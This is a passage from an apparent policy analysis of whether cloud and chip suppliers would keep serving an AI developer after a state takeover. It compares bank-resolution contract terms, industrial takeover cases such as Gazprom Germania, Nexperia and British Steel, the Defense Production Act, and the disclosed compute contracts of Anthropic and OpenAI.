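If a regulator or resolution authority intervenes at a customer, Microsoft promises that the authority will have "full administrator controls" over the services. This goes beyond the Board's four features. It could matter a great deal in a contested takeover, because continued supply is of little use to a state if the old managers still hold the main account and can delete data or lock out their successors.

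Microsoft also agrees to let the customer transfer its rights to an affiliate or to a buyer of all or part of the business. It will "neither terminate the Agreement nor suspend or delay" its performance, provided that the customer or the new owner pays all fees, including those for services before the transfer, and the two sides negotiate in good faith over a renewed or replacement contract. If they have not agreed within twelve months of the transfer, Microsoft may terminate.

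The condition about fees already owed is better for the supplier than American resolution law, which makes the supplier claim for earlier services alongside other creditors. A state that relied on Microsoft's contractual promise would have to pay the failed company's arrears in full.

If Microsoft ends the agreement because the customer failed to fix a breach, it will still provide the services month by month for up to twelve months, or longer if a regulator requires this in writing. The customer must pay for this period and can retrieve its data during it. Under AWS's published standard terms, a customer whose contract AWS ends for cause gets no such period.

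The amendment covers only customers supervised by a financial regulator, and it expires after 36 months at the latest, so a bank has to renew it. If a bank uses the amendment's special termination rights, Microsoft does not waive any of the bank's minimum purchase commitments. The two sides instead agree how to move that spending to other Microsoft services.

Google Cloud's guide summarizes its terms more briefly. Google "commits to continue providing the Services during resolution" and, on request, for 12 months after the contract ends. It will cooperate with resolution authorities and their appointees, and it lets departing customers move their data out without a transfer charge. The summary does not mention payment as a condition, though the contract probably does.

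Amazon Web Services (AWS) has also written an addendum for DORA. According to AWS's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, it supplements earlier addenda for financial customers, and eligible customers can request it from their AWS account team.

The table compares the public terms of Microsoft and Google with what the Single Resolution Board expects.

| Board's expectation | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
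|---|---|---|
| No exit because of resolution | Yes, if all old and new fees are paid | Commits to continue during resolution |
| Transfer to a new recipient | Consents to transfer to an affiliate or buyer | Not mentioned in the public guide |
| Service after the contract ends, for example 24 months | Up to 12 months, or longer if a regulator requires it | 12 months on request |
| Help with moving | Consultants at current rates | Advisory services on request; free data transfer out |
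| Service to divested units | Possible through a transfer, with 12 months to agree new terms | Not mentioned in the public guide |

Both companies offer 12 months as standard, half of the Board's 24. That may be enough to move a bank's customer records, but a developer might need more than a year to replace a large cluster of AI chips.

These terms also depend on a narrow trigger. Microsoft's amendment defines a regulator as "a prudential or conduct regulator with supervisory or resolution rights" over the customer or over Microsoft. The *DORA Addendum* (2024) from RSA, a security software supplier, lists share transfers, business transfers, insolvency orders and bail-ins, but ties them to an authority's powers under bank resolution law. Neither definition would cover a letter from a commerce secretary or an administrator appointed by a defence ministry. AI developers could reuse much of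 the wording but would have to redefine the triggering event.

### Direct oversight of cloud companies

Regulators have recently begun to supervise suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU designated 19 technology firms as critical to its financial sector, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Two months later, British regulators signed an agreement to cooperate with their European counterparts in overseeing such firms.

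The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created a British regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. *Critical third parties*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains that the Treasury normally acts on the regulators' recommendation but can also designate a company without one. The FCA shares oversight with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority.

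The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names one European subsidiary each of Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. An AI developer that buys computing power from an American parent company would therefore probably have a contract with a different legal entity from the one designated.

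Under the regime, regulators can set resilience standards, require the companies to test how they would handle severe disruptions, review their self-assessments and receive reports of serious incidents. PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* adds that the oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system and leaves the banks' own duties in place. None of these powers would oblige a cloud company to keep a particular customer. The regime mainly protects against outages and cyberattacks, which affect many banks at once.

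The regime may come to cover AI developers themselves. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The FCA has not announced plans to designate any AI model developer, although a review it published in July warned that concentrated markets for models and computing capacity could raise prices and restrict access for financial firms. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) says that further designations may follow.

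Designation would make a developer responsible to its banking customers for staying in operation, but it would not directly bind the developer's suppliers. However, the rules require critical third parties to manage supply chain risks, so a designated developer would probably have to examine what would happen if its own cloud provider withdrew. That could give AI developers their first regulatory reason to seek resolution-resilient terms.

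### How far banks have complied

The FSB's resolvability assessments review whether authorities could resolve the world's most systemically important banks in an orderly way. In the first round, inadequate arrangements for operational continuity were an obstacle at many of the banks. Some could not clearly show which companies and business lines relied on which services. Others had vague contracts, or contracts that let suppliers leave when the bank entered resolution, even if it had paid every bill. Some could not produce accurate information quickly enough.

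The Single Resolution Board then phased in its expectations, starting with resolution-resilient contracts for critical functions in 2020 and 2021, then core business lines, and expected banks to meet the full set by the end of 2023. Banks must now keep a searchable register of these contracts. It lists each contract's governing law, the events that allow early termination, the supplier's notice period and how many months of help the supplier provides after termination. It also records whether the contract is resolution-resilient, with "Partially" as a permitted answer. Officials preparing a resolution over a weekend could use the register to see which suppliers to call first.

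In 2023 the FSB reviewed whether its guidance still suited banks that rely heavily on outside technology companies. It concluded that the principles remained sound but that digital services made them harder to apply. A few providers dominate the market, so banks may struggle to negotiate continuity terms or predictable prices. Proprietary technology makes switching difficult. Cloud companies also use their own subcontractors, and a bank's data may be in another country. The FSB's 2024 note therefore asks banks to identify the subcontractors essential to a critical service and to ensure access to their own data wherever the supplier stores it.

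As the DORA deadline approached, Risk.net reported that thousands of vendor contracts would need new terms. The regulation gave existing contracts no transition period, as Google Cloud told customers when it published its updated terms, so banks could not wait until each contract came up for renewal to amend it. Standard addenda from the cloud companies made the amendments easier for both sides.

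The register and the addenda are evidence that suppliers have accepted the terms in writing, but not of how a supplier would behave if it wanted to leave. The FSB's concern about bargaining power suggests that even large banks, which could cite a legal duty, could not dictate the terms they got. An AI developer has no such duty to cite when it negotiates.

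## Whether suppliers kept supplying after states took over industrial companies

A stay gives a company a legal right to its supplies, but that right is of little use if nobody can make the supplier deliver. Banks have rarely had this problem, because most of their suppliers want to be paid and are subject to courts willing to enforce the stay. In 2023, the FDIC promised Silicon Valley Bank's vendors that they would be paid.

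Industrial takeovers have gone less smoothly. The gas company Gazprom Germania lost vital supplies after Germany took control of it in 2022, as did the chipmaker Nexperia after the Netherlands intervened there in September 2025. British Steel came close to losing vital supplies after Britain took over the running of the company in April 2025. A stay of the kind used for banks would not have prevented any of these problems.

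### Gazprom Germania and the loss of Russian gas

Gazprom Germania was the Berlin subsidiary of Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company. It sold gas to German utilities and factories and owned large storage sites. At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it had given up the company. An obscure Russian buyer had taken the shares and ordered the company to wind itself up. The sale needed the German government's approval but did not have it.

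On 4 April the German economy ministry put Gazprom Germania into trusteeship under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates gas and electricity networks, received the shareholders' voting rights and the power to replace and instruct managers. The company remained the same legal person, so it did not have to transfer its contracts. But much of its gas came from its former parent, Gazprom. On 11 May the Russian government put Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries on a sanctions list that barred Russian companies from dealing with them, and Gazprom stopped its deliveries.

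A German court could not restore the gas supply, because the wells were in Russia and Russian law now forbade Gazprom to deliver. Even with a perfectly drafted ban on termination, Germany would have had only a claim for damages.

Germany bought replacement gas on the open market. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, put the loss at about 10 million cubic metres a day and said other sellers could cover it. Industry estimates in June put the extra cost at up to €5 billion a year. The state bank KfW lent the company the money to keep trading, and by November the credit line had grown to €13.8 billion. That month the government nationalised the company, which it had renamed SEFE. A long-term substitute, a ten-year contract with Norway's Equinor, started in January 2024, about 20 months after the cut.

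The takeover did not release the company from its promises to its own customers. Its Singapore arm had agreed to supply liquefied gas to GAIL, an Indian state-owned company, but stopped delivering after Russia's sanctions. GAIL accepted $285 million in January 2025 to settle its claim. SEFE kept buying liquefied gas from Russia's Yamal plant under an older take-or-pay contract, arguing that it would have to pay even if it refused the gas. Russian sellers were evidently willing to supply a company owned by the German state when Moscow allowed it.

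### Nexperia and its divided production line

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Germany and Britain, and used to send many of them to its plant in Dongguan, China, for packaging and testing. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

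On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law never used before, because he feared that Nexperia's production and technology would move to China. For a year, his order barred the company from moving assets or changing its business or staff without approval. A week later a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent custodian.

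China responded on 4 October by blocking exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico. The Chinese subsidiaries also stopped following instructions from the head office in Nijmegen that month. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that head office accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and of opening unauthorized bank accounts. At the end of October, head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

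Head office had the wafers and the Chinese subsidiaries had the packaging plant, so each side could now stop the other. Neither government could give orders to both, because head office was under Dutch law and the subsidiaries were under Chinese law.

After talks between the American and Chinese presidents, China ended its export block on chips for civilian use in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. Wafer deliveries still did not resume, because the court measures remained and head office was still in dispute with its subsidiaries over payment and control. A stay would not have helped Dongguan, since the laws and clauses that protect banks generally let a supplier stop if the customer does not pay.

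Both halves of Nexperia have since looked for new partners. In August 2026 the Chinese arm said it had rebuilt a domestic wafer supply for two product families after 330 days of disruption, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). The 330 days appear to run from the Dutch order, not from the halt in deliveries. By November the arm's chief executive, John Chang, said the local chain covered every stage from design to manufacture, though the company was still moving existing products onto it.

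Wingtech said the Chinese arm had also built new information systems after its employees' accounts were blocked in March, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Dutch side has signed up India's Tata Electronics to make and package its chips, but IANS's *Nexperia partners Tata Electronics for chip manufacturing after fallout with Chinese parent* describes the planned semiconductor complex as still to come.

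More than a year after the Dutch order, Nexperia remains divided. The Dutch court measures are still in force, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026), and Wingtech has rejected a plan to split the business. A Chinese court has frozen Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Wingtech is suing Nexperia for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and in November Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for about $2 billion. These amounts are claims, not measured losses, but Wingtech's sales for the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90%.

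### British Steel and the cancelled ore

British Steel, which the Chinese group Jingye bought in 2020, runs the last two working blast furnaces in Britain, at Scunthorpe. In March 2025 Jingye rejected £500 million of government support and announced plans to close the furnaces, which it said were contributing to losses of £700,000 a day. A blast furnace that cools is expensive and difficult to restart, so a short gap in raw material supplies can do lasting damage.

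The threat to supply came from the customer, British Steel. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) reports that on 31 March officials learned that orders for raw materials were being cancelled and that cargoes were being diverted and not paid for. Only days' worth of stock remained above the minimum level. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but British Steel's owner, Jingye, did not agree, and ministers had no legal power to insist.

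The UK Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in one day. The Act lets the business secretary direct a steel company to keep using particular assets, and a direction can cover signing contracts, making payments and appointing officers. If the company disobeys or might disobey, the secretary may do anything the company could do, and the law treats the result as the company's own act. Jingye kept its shares in British Steel, but officials reached the site that evening, barred Jingye's representatives and blocked their access to the company's accounts.

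Raw materials reached the nearby port on 15 April. Ten days later the site was still only one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, and the ship carrying more arrived on 30 April. The government had bought £17.4 million of materials from two suppliers, the commodity trader Javelin and the Swedish state-owned mining company LKAB. Nothing in the auditors' account suggests that either had to be forced to supply, and apparently both needed only a customer that would pay.

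The Act does let ministers who have taken control of a company require anyone who deals with it to give whatever help ministers "may reasonably require". Refusing without a reasonable excuse can bring up to two years in prison. A person who complies cannot be sued for doing so, and ministers may compensate anyone who loses money. But the Act applies only in England and Wales, so it would have been hard to enforce against a mine in Sweden. By the end of January 2026 ministers had issued 17 instructions, all to British Steel and none to its suppliers.

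By that date the government had spent £377 million. It passed £359 million of this to the company, which spent 58% of it on raw materials. Stocks have been stable since the summer of 2025, although the plant has missed its production plan almost every week. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the spending at £555 million in September 2026. The committee accepted that the intervention had gained time and given suppliers short-term stability, but found no credible plan to make the company profitable, as ABC Color's *La nacionalización del acero británico está costando 1,5 millones diarios al contribuyente* (2026) reports.

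In July 2026 Britain replaced its orders with full ownership, despite Jingye's demands for compensation. The government used a property transfer, completed outside working hours "to ensure operational continuity", a minister told the Commons (Hansard, *British Steel*, 2026). The nationalisation law borrows from bank resolution, and another minister described it in the June debate as "very much modelled on the Banking Act 2009" (Hansard, 2026). The law also provides for "continuity obligations". In the Banking Act, these require a failed bank's group companies to keep serving the transferred business in return for reasonable payment. The steel law presumably places the same duty on the former owner's group, at least where British courts can reach it.

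### What the three takeovers can show

| Takeover | Who could stop supply | Whose law bound them | What got supply moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania, 2022 | Gazprom | Russia's | State loans to buy gas elsewhere |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Head office (wafers); Chinese subsidiaries and government (finished chips) | Dutch and Chinese respectively | Diplomacy for chips; new Chinese wafer makers |
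| British Steel, 2025 | Jingye, through the company's purchasing | Britain's, after the emergency Act | New managers and public money |

British Steel is the only one of the three cases in which a new law solved the problem within weeks, and there the person stopping supply was inside the country. The case also points to a risk that stays do not cover, because they restrain suppliers but not the customer's outgoing managers. Before a government took control, an AI developer's managers could cancel reserved computing capacity or let a payment lapse. The new controller would need access to the purchasing and payment accounts on the first day.

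Money solved much of the problem in the German and British cases because gas and ore are commodities with many sellers. Customers could also stockpile what they needed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, had built up about a year's stock of rail before the intervention at British Steel. Computing capacity is much scarcer and cannot be stored.

Each takeover was also an international dispute, so the cases are a poor guide to an American takeover of an American developer with American cloud providers, where no foreign government would be ordering the providers to leave. The cases are more relevant to a country like Britain or France, whose developers may rent computing power from American companies. If Washington objected to the takeover, it could forbid those companies to supply the developer. Its June 2026 directive to Anthropic shows that it is willing to cut off foreign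 users of advanced AI at short notice.

The cases cannot show how often suppliers leave, since they became well known partly because supply failed or nearly failed. A takeover in which every supplier stayed would attract little attention. None of the cases involved a supplier that was bound by a stay, fully paid and still determined to leave.

### Ordering a supplier to perform

A government can also go further than a stay and command the service itself. The main American power to do so is in the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under its priority rules, a federal agency can issue a "rated order", which works as follows:

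- The agency decides that it needs a product or service for national defence, a term that the Act defines broadly enough to cover the protection of critical infrastructure.
- The agency, or a contractor it authorizes, sends the supplier an order with a priority rating and delivery dates.
- The supplier must accept the order if it can fill it, even if other customers have to wait. It may refuse if it does not sell that item or if the buyer will not meet its usual payment terms.
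- The supplier places rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to do the work.

The supplier may not charge more than it would for a comparable order. A wilful breach carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not use it to keep a developer's engineers at work.

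Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 AI chips, of which a developer rents 60,000 and other customers rent 40,000. A rated order for 80,000 would take 20,000 away from the other customers, in breach of their contracts. Section 707 protects the provider from damages for anything that results from obeying the order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 an appeals court overturned an award of about $25 million to Eastern Air Lines, which had sued McDonnell Douglas over aircraft delivered late because of military demand during the Vietnam War. The court held that even informal government pressure could excuse the delay.

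Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory orders later settled with veterans and asked the government to repay them. The Supreme Court refused in 1996 because Section 707 gives a supplier a defence against claims but no right to reimbursement. The defence may also fail if a foreign customer sues in a foreign court.

The closest American precedent for forcing unwilling suppliers to keep supplying comes from California's energy crisis. In January 2001 gas companies threatened to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric because they doubted that the utility could pay. The Clinton administration ordered them to continue under the Defense Production Act and a natural gas law, and the Bush administration extended the order into early February. The gas kept flowing, and the utility went bankrupt that April. Critics questioned whether a civilian shortage was a matter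 of national defence. The case is encouraging for a government that wants to compel supply, but the gas companies were worried about being paid and did not object to the customer itself.

#### Cloud services and foreign suppliers

The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders cover services as well as goods, so rented computing capacity seems to be covered. The rules exclude some communications services, so whether they cover network connections could be disputed. No publicly known order requires a cloud company to serve an AI developer, although officials have threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic itself.

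A cloud provider might argue that Congress never meant a law from 1950 to settle who gets AI computing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that licensing AI models would need new legislation, partly because American courts expect Congress to authorize major policies clearly. The argument is weaker against a rated order, because Congress explicitly gave the president power to put defence orders first. It would be stronger if the government used such orders to run a consumer chatbot. Congress must renew the priority power periodically, whereas Section 707 is permanent.

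Rated orders bind companies in the United States, including the American subsidiaries of foreign groups, but they have no legal force abroad. Under US agreements with allies, including Britain, the Netherlands and Japan, foreign companies can volunteer to give American defence orders priority. An order to Nvidia could move a developer to the front of Nvidia's queue, but it could not compel the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's most advanced chips.

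#### How an order differs from a stay

A stay or override stops the supplier from ending the contract and leaves its terms unchanged. It requires no finding about national defence and takes nothing from the supplier's other customers. However, it cannot add capacity or help once the contract has expired. A rated order can do both, but it disadvantages the supplier's other customers, who have no claim for damages.

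A stay written into law or into the contract also works faster than a rated order, because it takes effect at the moment of the takeover. For a rated order, officials first have to identify the right supplier and draft an order specifying what it must deliver, and the supplier normally has some days to reply. A cloud company that wanted to leave could suspend the developer's account in the meantime.

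## Cloud and chip contracts of AI developers

A supplier that objected to a developer's new controller would first check its own contract. Few outsiders have seen one of these contracts in full, but Anthropic's stock market listing has revealed more about them than any earlier event. Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, so the public knows about its contracts mainly through its suppliers.

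Anthropic's disclosure also has large gaps. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes 33 exhibits to the prospectus. The exhibits it lists include a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud service contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Securities rules let a company black out terms it keeps confidential and considers immaterial, and Anthropic has removed chip prices, some conversion prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Most of what the public knows about the big cloud contracts therefore comes from short summaries that Anthropic wrote for investors.

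### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

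A confidential draft that Reuters saw in September gave minimums of $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. By the 2 November amendment, they had risen to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The table gives the latest reported figure for each supplier. Most of the exit terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which compiled them from the October filing.

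The Broadcom leases cover tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs. Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models, also rents them out.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic may leave | When the supplier may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's uncured material breach | Not stated |
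| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's uncured material breach | Not stated |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Microsoft's uncured material breach; capacity not yet delivered | Not stated |
| Broadcom (leases) | About $161.2 billion before interest | Five years per lease, some from 2026 | Default | Default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 | Same |
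| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | AMD's uncured material breach | Not stated |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Missed delivery or availability targets; uncured material breach | Not stated |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Missed milestones; uncured material breach; for $34.9 billion, no facility lease | For $34.9 billion, no facility lease |

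These amounts come to roughly $660 billion, although some are minimums, some are ceilings and AMD's is an estimate. Data centre and power contracts presumably make up much of the difference from Anthropic's total. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) notes that Anthropic's total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity, which the company expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Some deals are harder to trace. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* mentions one with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, that appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings.

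Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments, so it owes the minimum whether or not it uses the servers. The Google and Amazon contracts require a "true-up", a payment that covers any shortfall. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, if Anthropic had bought only $80 billion of services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion.

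Take-or-pay terms would burden a government that took over a developer in order to slow it down. Sean calculates that if the state bought the shares and halted training, the company would still owe the three cloud companies an average of about $34 billion a year. The FDIC can cancel a failed bank's contracts and leave the supplier with a limited claim, but no US law gives the government a comparable power over a solvent AI developer.

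### Whom "non-cancelable" binds

In its summaries, Anthropic tells investors when it can cancel a payment commitment. Its commitment to Microsoft, for example, is "non-cancelable except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach", according to the draft that CNA quotes. This must describe only Anthropic's right to cancel, because no cloud company would accept a contract that it could not terminate even if the customer never paid. Microsoft presumably has termination rights of its own, at least for non-payment, and one of them might cover a change of control.

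The reported terms for Google and Amazon also leave open whether either supplier could cancel after a change of control. There is some indirect evidence that neither could. A company selling shares must warn investors of material risks, and a supplier's right to cancel a $110 billion contract after a change of owner would probably count as one. The accounts by Sean, Tom's Hardware and Infobae mention no such warning. Anthropic does warn that outside suppliers could curtail, reprice or end its access to computing power, but prospectuses routinely include such general warnings.

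According to CNA, neither side may cancel Broadcom's chip leases except after a default. That protects Anthropic well if "default" means only a missed payment. But equipment leases often define default more broadly, to include insolvency, a default on other debts and sometimes a change of control. Even a lease without a separate change-of-control clause can therefore allow the owner to take the chips back after a takeover.

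The SpaceX agreement offers the least protection. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported SpaceX's disclosure in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that it "has not committed to leasing Colossus", the data centre in question, "for years", correcting some analysts who had taken the deal for a three-year commitment, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* explains that the short term lets SpaceX reclaim the chips if its own models need them.

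The arrangement has since grown to two agreements that together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that notice given at the earliest date would end one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. An override that covers only takeover-related grounds would not block such a notice, or any other termination for convenience.

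Much of Anthropic's future capacity is uncertain for other reasons. According to the November amendment, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of the commitments depends on termination rights or on conditions such as a supplier's ability to obtain financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Almost all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, so the loss would not affect a government immediately.

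A takeover could make these conditions easier or harder to meet. Lenders might welcome a government-backed tenant, or they might fear that the new owner would cut the developer's sales. A reluctant supplier might also let a condition fail. Lambda, for example, can leave most of its contract if it does not secure its facility lease in time. If Lambda had stopped trying to secure the lease, Anthropic could argue, as the seller did in the Verisk case, that a company may not rely on a failure it caused.

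### Reasons to stay and reasons to leave

The size of these contracts gives suppliers a strong reason to keep a paying customer. Amazon's $110 billion equals about 19% of the future revenue its cloud customers had contracted by the end of September, according to Sean. SpaceX may depend on Anthropic even more. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that Bloomberg reported the customer was Anthropic.

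When computing capacity is scarce, a supplier that got out of an old contract could sell the same servers to someone else at a higher price. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Capacity on Nvidia chips is the easiest to resell because most AI companies can use them. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease again because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

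Some suppliers also have a buyer committed to taking capacity they cannot sell. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, through 2032. CoreWeave would therefore lose less from a customer's departure than a supplier without that promise would.

The three large cloud companies supply Anthropic, have invested in it, sell rival models and sell Claude to their own customers. Sales through the three clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. A cloud company that opposed a takeover could do great damage by removing Claude from its catalogue, even if it kept every server running. Anthropic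 would then have less money to pay for the servers, and a missed payment would give the supplier an ordinary right to terminate the contract.

The cloud companies' investments probably make them more cautious about cutting off the servers. Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9%, by Bloomberg's calculation in the same article, and a cutoff would destroy much of the stake's value. That restraint would disappear if a government had already wiped out the shareholders.

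### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI buys computing from several suppliers. It has a $300 billion contract with Oracle and has raised its commitment to Amazon by $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. In October 2025 Microsoft said OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. CoreWeave (2025) put the value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to about $22.4 billion. OpenAI is also developing its own chips with help from Broadcom.

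Cloud providers also depend on AI developers. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion in future revenue that customers had promised to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has promised Oracle $300 billion, so Oracle would be badly hurt if it refused to serve OpenAI under a new controller. Microsoft might feel less pressure to keep serving OpenAI, because it also has rights to OpenAI's technology.

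A redacted version of CoreWeave's March 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is public. It names the customer as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an operating subsidiary in the OpenAI group. If a state bought shares in the parent company, CoreWeave's customer would still be the same legal entity.

The contract defines control as direct or indirect ownership or control of more than half of the voting interests. This definition determines which companies count as OpenAI's affiliates, and CoreWeave must serve affiliates when OpenAI asks it to. A state that bought a majority of OpenAI and then created a new company might therefore be able to have CoreWeave serve the new company as an affiliate, without transferring the contract. The order of these steps matters, as it did under Google's published terms. However, CoreWeave could dispute whether a government is an "entity" that can control OpenAI in the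 contract's sense. OpenAI OpCo would also have to remain in existence and pay the bills. The agreement forbids OpenAI to transfer its rights to a third party except where it expressly allows this.

CoreWeave assigned part of its OpenAI agreement to a subsidiary that borrowed money, according to CoreWeave's loan agreement, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Lenders usually want this arrangement because it puts the customer's payments and the debt in the same company. They also usually restrict how the borrower may change the contracts that support the loan. After a takeover, a government could thus find CoreWeave's managers willing to amend the agreement but unable to do so without their lenders' consent.

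#### AMD's warrant

Under its deal with the chipmaker AMD, OpenAI plans to deploy AMD chips that use up to six gigawatts of electricity. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the right to the shares in stages, beginning when it deploys the first gigawatt.

Under the warrant that AMD filed, if AMD ends its supply agreement with OpenAI early for cause, OpenAI loses its right to any shares it has not yet earned or cannot yet buy. "For cause" ordinarily means after a serious breach by the other side, so a change of owner would not be enough by itself. But if a state took over OpenAI and cut its orders, the company might be in breach. AMD could then end the agreement and avoid issuing those shares, so it has more to gain from termination than an ordinary supplier.

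### Suspension without termination

A cloud supplier can stop a developer's work without ending the contract, because standard terms such as AWS's give it broad rights to suspend service. The contract continues during a suspension, and the customer may still owe some fees.

OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave shows that a large customer can negotiate something much narrower. CoreWeave may suspend service for only a few reasons:

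- A law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it.
- A regulator with oversight authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates makes a legally binding demand.
- The two companies have agreed on a planned outage.
- An event beyond CoreWeave's control prevents performance.

A separate clause on fees adds another ground for suspension, presumably non-payment. The grounds do not include a new owner, a government-appointed manager or the customer's insolvency.

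The contract also requires CoreWeave to tell OpenAI immediately about a suspension unless the law forbids this, share what it knows about the cause, keep the interruption as short as possible and use its best efforts to restart service. If a law enforcement order caused the suspension, CoreWeave must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests to challenge the order. OpenAI generally does not pay for services it does not receive, so a long suspension would cost CoreWeave money.

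The US government addressed its June 2026 directive to the developer, Anthropic. If OpenAI received a similar letter, CoreWeave could not suspend service on that ground alone, because nobody would have made a binding demand on CoreWeave. AWS would have far more room to cut off a developer, because its published terms allow termination to comply with mere government requests. The CoreWeave contract protects the developer less against a government with power over CoreWeave itself. An American agency could order CoreWeave to suspend a developer that a foreign state had taken over, and the contract would excuse CoreWeave for obeying.

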